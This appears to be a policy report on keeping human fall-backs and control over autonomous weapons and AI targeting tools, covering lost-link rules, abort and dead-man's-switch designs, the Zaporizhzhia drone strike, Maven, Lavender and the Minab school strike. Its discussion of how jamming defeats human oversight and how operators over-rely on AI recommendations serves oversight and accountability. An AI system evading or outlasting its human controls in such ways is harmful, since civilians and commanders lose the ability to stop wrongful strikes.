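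*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby-traps, limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may remain active. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

The two figures also show how reliable the back-up must be. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in 10% of mines and the back-up fails independently with probability $q$, then:

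$$0.10 \times q = 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.01$$

The back-up may therefore fail no more than once in 100 times. The protocol's example is a battery that the mine needs in order to work and that eventually runs out. Like the railway air brake, this back-up needs no signal from anyone.

Under the protocol, forces that lay anti-personnel mines by hand must either use mines that meet the same limits or fence, mark and monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving it. A weapon can thus rely on people for its safety only while they are watching it. The protocol makes an exception for a force that enemy action drives out of the area, and an army might argue by analogy that jamming excuses it from supervising its drones. But the exception leaves live mines unguarded, which is a good reason to build limits into any drone that an enemy might jam.

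Neither treaty was written for drones, and the time limits would need to be much shorter. A drone flying at 150 km/h could travel 150 km in the hour allowed to a drifting mine. Self-destruction is also less attractive for a drone, which may be over a town at the time. Disarming the warhead and landing in an open field would often be safer, if the drone can find one.

### The Pentagon's lost-communications rule

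In 2012 the first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried by uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It could continue attacking a tank the operator had chosen, for example, but could not select and engage another. The department kept the rule when it updated the directive in 2017.

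The Department of Defense dropped that sentence from the 2023 version, but other provisions cover some of the same ground.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| New targets after a lost link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select them | No separate rule, but a weapon designed to select them counts as autonomous and usually needs senior approval |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
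| If the weapon cannot keep within the limits | It ends the engagement or "seeks" operator input before continuing | It ends the engagement or "obtains" operator input before continuing |

The newer wording on limits is stricter. A weapon with no link to its operator cannot get input from anyone, so if it cannot stay within its limits, it has to stop.

The 2012 rule was also less absolute than it sounds, because it was one of the conditions for skipping review by senior officials. A weapon designed to pick new targets after losing its link would not have met those conditions, but its developers could apparently still have asked the officials for approval. The 2023 version of the directive would normally require them to ask. Both versions let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

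Even so, the old sentence was useful because it specifically mentioned a lost link and gave testers something to check. They could cut the link during a trial and see whether the weapon went after a target that nobody had chosen.

The 2023 version also leaves unclear what an operator-supervised weapon should do when its link is lost. It exempts some of these weapons from senior review, including those that defend uncrewed ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Suppose an uncrewed ship has an automatic gun and an enemy jams the link to its supervisor. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement even if the weapon has failed, and it lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure. On a strict reading, the gun would have to stop firing when the link drops, or it was never operator-supervised. A navy would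 probably resist that reading, since it would let an enemy switch off the ship's defences by jamming the link. The directive could resolve this by adding a sentence on lost links.

### Loitering munitions and the abort signal

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself by diving into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, searches for radar signals and attacks the radar without anyone on the ground steering or approving the dive. The later Harop adds a camera and a link, so an operator can watch the attack and call it off. The American Switchblade has a similar "wave-off" function.

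An abort function protects civilians only while the abort order can reach the munition. If the munition is programmed to dive unless it receives an order to stop, the attack goes ahead when the link is jammed. Jamming stops the attack if the munition instead needs a continuous permission signal to dive. Engineers sometimes call this second design a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding down.

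Military planners can object that a dead man's switch gives the enemy an easy defence, which is to jam the link. A compromise is to require continuous permission until the last few seconds and then let the dive continue without it. The operator can check the target until shortly before impact, and the enemy has to jam the link earlier, and so from farther away, to stop the attack.

A munition like the Harpy has no abort function, so its safety depends on choosing the right search area and on how distinctive its targets are. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, but the Harpy cannot detect whether the radar is in an empty field or beside an apartment block.

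### Drones that finish the attack alone

The war in Ukraine has made lost links routine. Small attack drones fly low and their targets often have jammers, so the video may fail just before impact. Both armies have responded by giving drones software that can lock onto a target through the camera. The operator finds and marks the target on the video, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone into it, with or without a link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, notes that until recently this final stage was the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks.

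Such a drone keeps going after a target that a person chose, so it would have satisfied the Pentagon's 2012 rule. The operator's judgment also has little time to become outdated. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 100 km/h hits its target 18 seconds later. In that time a civilian could still walk into the area, or the lock could slip from a military truck to the car next to it, but the danger is limited.

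The danger grows if the software takes over earlier. Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia computer in an upgraded version of Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. The agency believes the computer could let the drone recognise targets and guide itself to them without satellite navigation. A drone takes almost three hours to fly 500 km at 180 km/h, so any judgment about civilians made before launch would be that old when the drone arrived.

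Ukrainian intelligence also reported that another Russian drone, the V2U, uses image recognition to select targets by itself. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports its use near the city of Sumy.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts and officials told The New York Times that the drone responsible, a cheap model called Molniya, was fully autonomous. They believe that an operator programmed it to fly to the station and that its software then chose a target there, perhaps propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that these were the first deaths Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting.

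The evidence that nobody was controlling the drone is strong. Meduza reports that the Molniyas investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. A drone without an antenna has no link to an operator, so no operator could have called off the attack, even without jamming.

There is less evidence that software chose the final target. Ukrainian experts read the unencrypted data on the drone's computer and found terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of objects it had been trained to attack. Reporters photographed Nvidia computers in the wreckage of two other drones, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A drone could also reach a petrol station using only terrain images and crash into whatever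 was there. The Ukrainian account is plausible and detailed, but it comes from one side in the war, and the reports by Meduza, The Insider and others all draw on the same investigation.

Some supporting evidence predates the strike. In late June, Ukrainian units shot down Molniyas with AI components for the first time, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). In early July, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia was using them in large numbers and that they could complete an attack under heavy jamming, as Novinky's *Rusové v Záporoží hromadně nasadili autonomní drony s AI* (2026) reported. This evidence also comes from Ukraine, but it could not have been invented to explain the deaths on 6 July.

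The technology will be hard to keep out of other wars. The computers cost a few hundred dollars, and although Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, buyers can get them on resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

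### Does jamming make human fall-backs obsolete?

One argument against planning for human takeovers is that capable enemies will jam links, a person cannot take over without a link, and a drone that stops whenever its link fails will lose to one that keeps fighting. On this view, armed forces should put their effort into better software instead.

One answer is to keep the link by using a cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The operator can see the target and change the drone's course until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so this works for attacks near the front line but not for a three-hour flight.

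People can also make the important decisions before launch, by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Guided missiles already work this way. The Pentagon still calls a "fire and forget" missile semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

How well this works depends on how many other things the weapon might mistake for its target. Suppose there are $\rho$ such look-alikes per square kilometre when the search begins and another $r$ per square kilometre arrive each hour. If they are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is present at some point during a search of area $A$ lasting $T$ hours is:

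$$P = 1-e^{-(\rho A + rAT)}$$

Suppose there is one look-alike per 50 square kilometres, and one more arrives per 100 square kilometres each hour. If a drone looking for a parked missile launcher may search one square kilometre for five minutes, there is about a 2% chance that a look-alike will be there. If the launcher drove off ten minutes ago at up to 30 km/h, it could be anywhere within 5 km, an area of about 79 square kilometres. If the drone may search all of that area for ten minutes, the chance rises to 82%.

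The difference is large enough to matter, even though the drone will not necessarily attack the look-alike and real trucks keep to roads instead of scattering at random. Limits set before launch can replace an operator quite well for stationary targets such as bridges and parked vehicles, but much less well for moving targets, which armed forces particularly want autonomous drones to hunt. A more distinctive target helps. If the launcher's radar signal made look-alikes 100 times rarer, the chance for the wider search would fall back to about 2%.

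The limits also have to hold while the enemy is jamming. An onboard clock can enforce a time limit without any outside signal, but spoofing can defeat an area limit. The terrain images found in the Molniya suggest a partial solution. A drone that can find a petrol station by comparing its camera view with stored pictures could use the same method to check that it is still inside its permitted area.

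Even strict limits cannot correct a bad decision made before launch. If the Ukrainian account is right, a person did choose the place in Zaporizhzhia before launch, and it was a petrol station in a city. Limits also cannot account for anything that happens after launch, such as a surrender or a bus pulling in. They work best when the flight is short, the target is distinctive and somebody has looked at the area recently.

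Jamming prevents a human from taking over while it lasts, but a weapon can still enter a safe state, because that needs no link. Continuing without an operator may be acceptable for attacks on fixed targets within tight limits. The better default for a drone searching a wide area for moving targets is to stop attacking when the link fails, even though some targets will escape.

The plan should also cover how people take over again if the link returns. The operator may have been out of contact for 20 minutes and will know little about what the drone has seen or done. When it reconnects, the drone should keep its weapons disabled and first send its position, fuel level, remaining weapons and a record of any attack it has made. It should regain permission to fire only after a named operator has accepted control, because another unit may have moved into the area while the link was down.

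## What does fall-back mean for AI that recommends targets?

When a drone loses its link, nobody can take over from the machine. With software that recommends targets, a person already approves each strike, so there is no obvious manual mode to switch to. A commander who stops trusting the software would therefore change nothing by ordering people to approve every target.

That approval is also less independent of the software than it looks. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a tool that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target, and the tool proposes aircraft and munitions. By the time the file reaches the officer who authorises the strike, the software has influenced which targets are on the list,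 their order and how risky each attack appears.

The most useful fall-back for AI that recommends targets is to check a target, or develop it from scratch, using evidence that did not pass through the AI. A commander can also slow the strikes so that people have time for these checks, or stop using the AI.

### Maven's speed and what it leaves out

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the US military's main targeting software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, writes in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone video, which analysts often watched for 16 hours a day. Maven now brings many kinds of intelligence into one program. Stanley has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them, as KTVZ reports. Senior officials said that Maven identified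 top-priority targets in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and helped choose the weapons used against them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, Stanley said that coordinating targeting across the Middle East now takes hours instead of weeks. The two figures presumably cover different steps, and neither shows how long a person spent checking a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true, but a person could spend hours on a final decision or make it within seconds.

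Press accounts don't settle this either. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a New Yorker report that a person needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. The number of clicks is not very informative, since an analyst could spend an hour on research between clicks.

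Withdrawing Maven would have drawbacks for civilians as well as for the military. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that the command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Some of that information could have shown that a target was a mistake. However, processing more information does not guarantee fewer deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased after the technology arrived. The increase alone does not show that AI was responsible, because the number and type of strikes may have changed too.

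### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used two well-known systems of this kind in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, while the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. By their account, the army began to rely on the system after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% of them correct.

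The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts may partly reflect a difference between rules and practice, since officers may not have had time for the examination the rules require.

If the officers' figures are right, reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or roughly 23 analysts working eight-hour days for 100 days. An army at war could probably find 23 analysts, so the short reviews look more like a choice to move fast than the result of an unavoidable staff shortage. At 90% accuracy, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong, and the short reviews would have missed most of these errors because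 confirming that a target is a man does not reveal that he is a civil-defence worker.

Israeli officials have been more open about the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. The military has said that an analyst reviews each recommendation, aiming for a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification.

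Complete agreement between analysts and the system is a poor measure of how well the analysts check its recommendations, because an analyst who approved everything without looking would also agree every time. A better test would be to plant some wrong recommendations in an exercise and count how many the analysts reject.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT. The school's grounds had once been part of the neighboring naval compound, which the United States intended to bomb, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The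 investigation*.

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon has not published them. An official told CNN (in a story carried by KEYT) that the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Almost everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters, often anonymously. The Washington Post (2026) anonymously interviewed more than a dozen people for its story on the strike.

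The first accounts blamed people and old data. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error. Albergotti's sources believed that the compound came from a list the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed changes visible in satellite images. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, one analyst had noted the changes years before the strike, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected.

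AI featured more prominently in a Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September. According to Torpey's summary, officials involved in the Pentagon review described a cascade of preventable failures, including overreliance on Maven. Erfan (2026) gives more detail from Bloomberg in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than its evidence. Staff used Maven to condense hours of vetting into minutes, and some expected it to flag the stale intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in them.

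According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes adds that the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved.

Both accounts could be true. Maven could have recommended the site because it was already on a list made by people. In that case, the error began with the data, and reliance on Maven removed a chance to catch it. If staff took the lack of a warning to mean the file was sound, they made an error of omission. This reading is plausible, but no published official finding confirms it.

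A congressional hearing on 16 September did not settle the matter. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This was a general warning about AI targeting, not a finding about Minab, and the witnesses spoke two days before Bloomberg published its investigation.

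### Evidence that does not share the error

Setting Maven aside might not have saved the school. The outdated description of the site was apparently in the military's own database, so an officer who checked the database without Maven would still have seen the site listed as a naval compound. A check has to be independent of the records that feed the AI as well as the AI itself.

Suppose 10 targets in a list of 1,000 are wrong because the records behind them are out of date. A reviewer who compares every target with a recent image and spots 80% of the errors leaves two wrong targets on the list. If the reviewer rereads the old records instead, all ten remain, and having three reviewers reread them would not remove any.

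At Minab, independent evidence was easy to find. Albergotti writes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer, explains that officers are expected to verify older target data with imagery or data from another intelligence agency. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike, and can ask for software to compare old and new images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison.

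There may even have been a trigger for fall-back. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the later report that staff expected Maven to flag the problem and it did not. The alerts may have been in another program, or may have warned only that the file was old, not that the site had changed.

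An alert that a hurried officer can dismiss is a weak trigger. A stronger design would lock any target whose latest image is older than, say, 90 days, until a named person attaches a newer image and confirms what it shows. The commander could still override the lock for an urgent target, but would have to record the reason.

Someone also has to be available to do the checking. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Erfan's summary of Bloomberg says that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. The compound had been on file for years, so a team of ten could have checked it long before the war without delaying any strikes, even though it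 could not have checked 1,000 targets in a day.

Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World, 2026, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*). Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. This is close to the opposite of a human fall-back, though it may help. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, since it can compare far more images and documents than a person. But the new check is independent only if it uses fresh evidence, and staff could come to rely on it just as some reportedly relied on Maven.

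### Twenty people or 2,000

Falling back to fully manual targeting would take far more people. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes exercises in which about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The ratio is only a rough guide, because an exercise is easier than a war and the two groups may not have done exactly the same work. Stanley made the same general point in a statement to Congress, saying that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people".

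Taken at face value, the comparison means that each target takes 100 times as much work without Maven. If the software vanished and the same 20 people stayed, a cell that had produced 100 targets a day would produce one. The calculation is less obvious if the cell keeps Maven but builds a share $s$ of its targets by hand. Its output, as a fraction of normal, is then:

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+100s} = \frac{1}{1+99s}$$

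| Share of targets built by hand | Targets a day from 20 people | People needed for 100 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |
| 5% | 17 | 119 |
| 10% | 9 | 218 |
| All | 1 | 2,000 |

Building one target in 100 by hand would halve the cell's output, because that one target takes as much work as 100 others. An army that plans to "go manual" and keep up the same pace needs nearly 2,000 trained people on standby.

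Checking a target should take much less work than building one. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If an independent check took half an hour, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours, or about 42 people each working one 12-hour shift. At two hours per check, it would take 167 people. These durations are assumptions, and some targets would need far longer, but a large military could supply that many people. Keeping Maven and checking its targets independently is therefore a much more realistic fall-back than doing without it.

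If a commander cannot find enough reviewers, the number of targets has to fall. The daily limit is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the time a proper check takes. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts can do 480 half-hour checks a day. If the commander demands 1,000 targets, each check shrinks to about 14 minutes. An order to "check more carefully" should therefore come with a maximum number of strikes, because staff cannot obey it without enough time for each check.

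AI can also improve accuracy yet increase the number of wrong strikes, if it allows many more strikes overall. If it halved the share of wrong targets from 2% to 1% but allowed ten times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes would rise fivefold.

Commanders may object that a slower campaign gives the enemy time to recover. This is a serious problem for strikes on mobile missile launchers, which can leave or fire during a long review, but a much smaller one for strikes on a compound that has stood in the same place for years. A partial fall-back could require slow checks for fixed targets and keep a faster process for launchers that analysts can currently see. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the September hearing, also questions how much the speed achieves. He told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and nearly nine months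 after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces.

### When to pause or withdraw the tool

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. According to Torpey's account of the Bloomberg report, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. The campaign nevertheless reached 13,000 targets within a month.

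A pause should match the suspected fault. If commanders had withdrawn Maven after Minab but kept working through the same target lists, they would still have been using stale data. A narrower rule could suspend only strikes on fixed targets that rely on imagery older than a certain date. If the software itself were at fault, for example because a new version labelled lorries as launchers, commanders would need to suspend every target that version had recommended.

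That second kind of pause needs a record of which targets the software influenced. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that after reported AI-enabled strikes killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. A military that cannot tell which strikes involved AI cannot find the other targets that might contain the same error. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want targeting tools to keep readable logs of how they reached each recommendation. At a minimum, each target file should show the software version, the date of every source and what the reviewer checked separately.

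### Losing the model

A targeting tool can also lose the AI model inside it. Anthropic makes Claude, a language model that Palantir built into Maven. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), in February 2026 the Pentagon rejected safeguards that Anthropic had proposed for its contract, designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Anthropic's objections concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, so Claude was still part of Maven when the Iran war began.

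The effect of removing Claude depends on what it was doing, and accounts of that differ. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

If the narrower descriptions of Claude's role are accurate, losing Claude would be a partial fall-back. Maven would keep its maps, imagery and planning tools, and analysts would read the documents themselves. If a file that takes ten minutes with a summary takes 40 without one, the same staff would handle a quarter as many files. The staffing comparison implies a much larger drop, to 1%, if Maven were lost altogether. If Claude was choosing the targets, losing it would bring output closer to that 1%.

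A six-month phase-out gives engineers time to prepare, but other losses could come without notice. According to Stanley's statement, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. A second supplier would not help if both companies' models ran in the data centre that was hit. The Pentagon plans portable "data centers in a box" that can work without an outside connection, which would protect against this if a suitable model were already installed on them.

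One way to reduce dependence on a single company is to make the model replaceable. US law already requires major weapons programmes to use a modular design, so that a new supplier can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. Similarly, under the White House's 2025 guidance on buying AI, agencies should seek contracts that let them move data and models between suppliers, although national security systems are exempt. In Maven, a modular design would let Palantir send the same request to Claude or another company's model through a standard connection.

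Connecting a replacement model is easier than making sure analysts can use it well. Two models with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes, and analysts who have learned where one tends to go wrong may not recognise the other's errors. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that tests of a model reveal little about how people use it in a hurried, hierarchical military setting. The military should therefore test a replacement with real analysts under time pressure. Some of the test files should contain known faults, such as a file on a naval compound where one building has become a school.

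The replacement model could run in the background on the same files as the main model before anyone needs it, so that staff can compare their outputs. A person should look at the original documents whenever the models disagree. Staff should also check some of the files on which they agree, because both models may have used the same outdated record.

A targeting cell also needs to practise working without a language model. If it switches the model off for a day during an exercise, it can measure how many targets its staff can properly verify from the original sources. That number could then be the daily limit on strikes if the model becomes unavailable during a war.

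## What do current laws and policies require?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not require a targeting cell to practise working without its AI model. Even for weapons, most official texts require only that people can stop the machine, and few require that people can then do its job or specify in advance who would.

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last rewrote in 2023. Two Senate bills from June 2026 would put more detailed requirements into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Britain has AI principles for its armed forces, and more than 50 countries have endorsed the US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible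 Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The table compares these texts with the five parts of a complete protocol.

| Text | Trigger | Mode | Named person | Means and skill | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon cannot keep within its limits, or shows unintended behaviour | Operators can deactivate functions | No | Training and clear controls | Auditable technology and data sources |
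| Kelly's bill | The system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack | Manual control, where practicable | No | Regular tests of manual skills | Target data, decision logic and operator actions |
| Coons–Reed bill | As in the directive, plus illegal behaviour | People can disengage or deactivate the system | No | Training and clear controls | System data collected after initial testing |
| Political Declaration | Unintended behaviour | Disengaging or deactivating, given as an example | No | Training, including on automation bias | Auditable documentation |
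| British AI principles | None specified | "Clearly defined means" of human control | Responsibility must be clear | People must understand the system | None specified |

Only Kelly's bill calls for a full fall-back mode, in which a person continues the task. Deactivating a weapon only puts it in a safe state.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks of a weapon

The directive requires a weapon to stop or request input when it cannot keep within its limits. It also requires feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These rules would allow a destroyer's crew to turn off automatic fire against aircraft but keep it against missiles. They don't require designers to offer this option, however, and a weapon with a single off switch would probably comply.

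The directive also applies the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The one most relevant to fall-backs is "governable", which calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

This principle works best when the misbehaviour is easy to see, as with the Reaper that flew towards the Afghan border in 2009. It would have helped much less with the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003, because Patriot was working as designed and its crew had no odd behaviour to react to.

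The directive's rules on people are fairly general. The armed services must provide training, doctrine and controls that trained operators can readily understand, but the directive does not set a test of whether a crew can still identify an aircraft by hand. Its auditing rule is similarly weak. It could help an investigator find out how a classifier works, but not who controlled the weapon at a given moment or what the screen showed.

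### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

In the United States, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment starts the process again.

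A weapon needs this review even if it has a fall-back mode in which a person approves each target.

The directive exempts from the review semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles. This last exemption applies only if the weapon selects "materiel" targets, meaning objects such as missiles and drones, so a supervised gun that selected people would need the review.

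A new air-defence system like Patriot or Phalanx would probably qualify for the defensive exemption. The exemption makes sense because such weapons must react quickly and usually fire at uncrewed objects. Yet Patriot and Aegis crews shot down the friendly aircraft in 2003 and 2024. The directive's rules on limits, controls and training still apply to exempt weapons, but the three officials do not have to check that a crew could take over.

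The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report more about such decisions. The defence act for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and state the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration.

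These requirements don't let Congress stop a waiver, but they make it harder to grant one quietly. The Pentagon still doesn't have to send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring one, which seems sensible because an "urgent" exception that lasts for years amounts to a new policy.

The directive is easier to change than a law. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That made the new version due by 3 September. Small Wars Journal reports that the memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable and aims to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Neither aim requires a fall-back mode, so an update could meet both and still drop the clauses on ending engagements and deactivating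 functions.

### Does the directive cover targeting software?

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it should not. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

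If the definition of a weapon system covered Maven, Maven's interface would have to show clearly which actions the software performs and which the analyst performs. That could help an analyst who assumes the software has already checked the date of an image. But the directive's rules on ending an engagement make little sense for a program that produces a list, so a separate rule for targeting software might work better than a wider definition of weapons.

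Congress has begun to create such a rule. The 2026 defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, covering performance, testing and compliance with ethical principles. It must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. In practice, this could extend something like the "governable" principle to targeting tools.

However, a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven should easily pass that threshold, but a specialised tool used by a targeting cell of 20 people would not. The number of users is a poor measure of risk, since a small cell with good software can select many targets.

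### Kelly's bill and its qualifications

Kelly's bill, introduced on 4 June 2026 as S. 4682, would come closest to requiring a complete protocol. It would require autonomous weapons and other military AI to have "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when they are degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack. It would also require that operators have enough information about a system's status and logic to understand and control it.

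These design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the fail-safe rule is also limited to "when appropriate given system design". Some flexibility is necessary, because nobody can take manual control of a missile two seconds before impact. But the wording about design is close to circular. A company that builds a drone without a radio receiver could argue that manual control is not appropriate for that design, even though the rule is meant to influence whether the drone has a receiver.

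Manual control also does not work when an enemy jams a drone's link. The bill would be stronger if it required either manual control or, where no person can take over, a defined safe state. The developer could explain in writing which of the two the weapon has and why.

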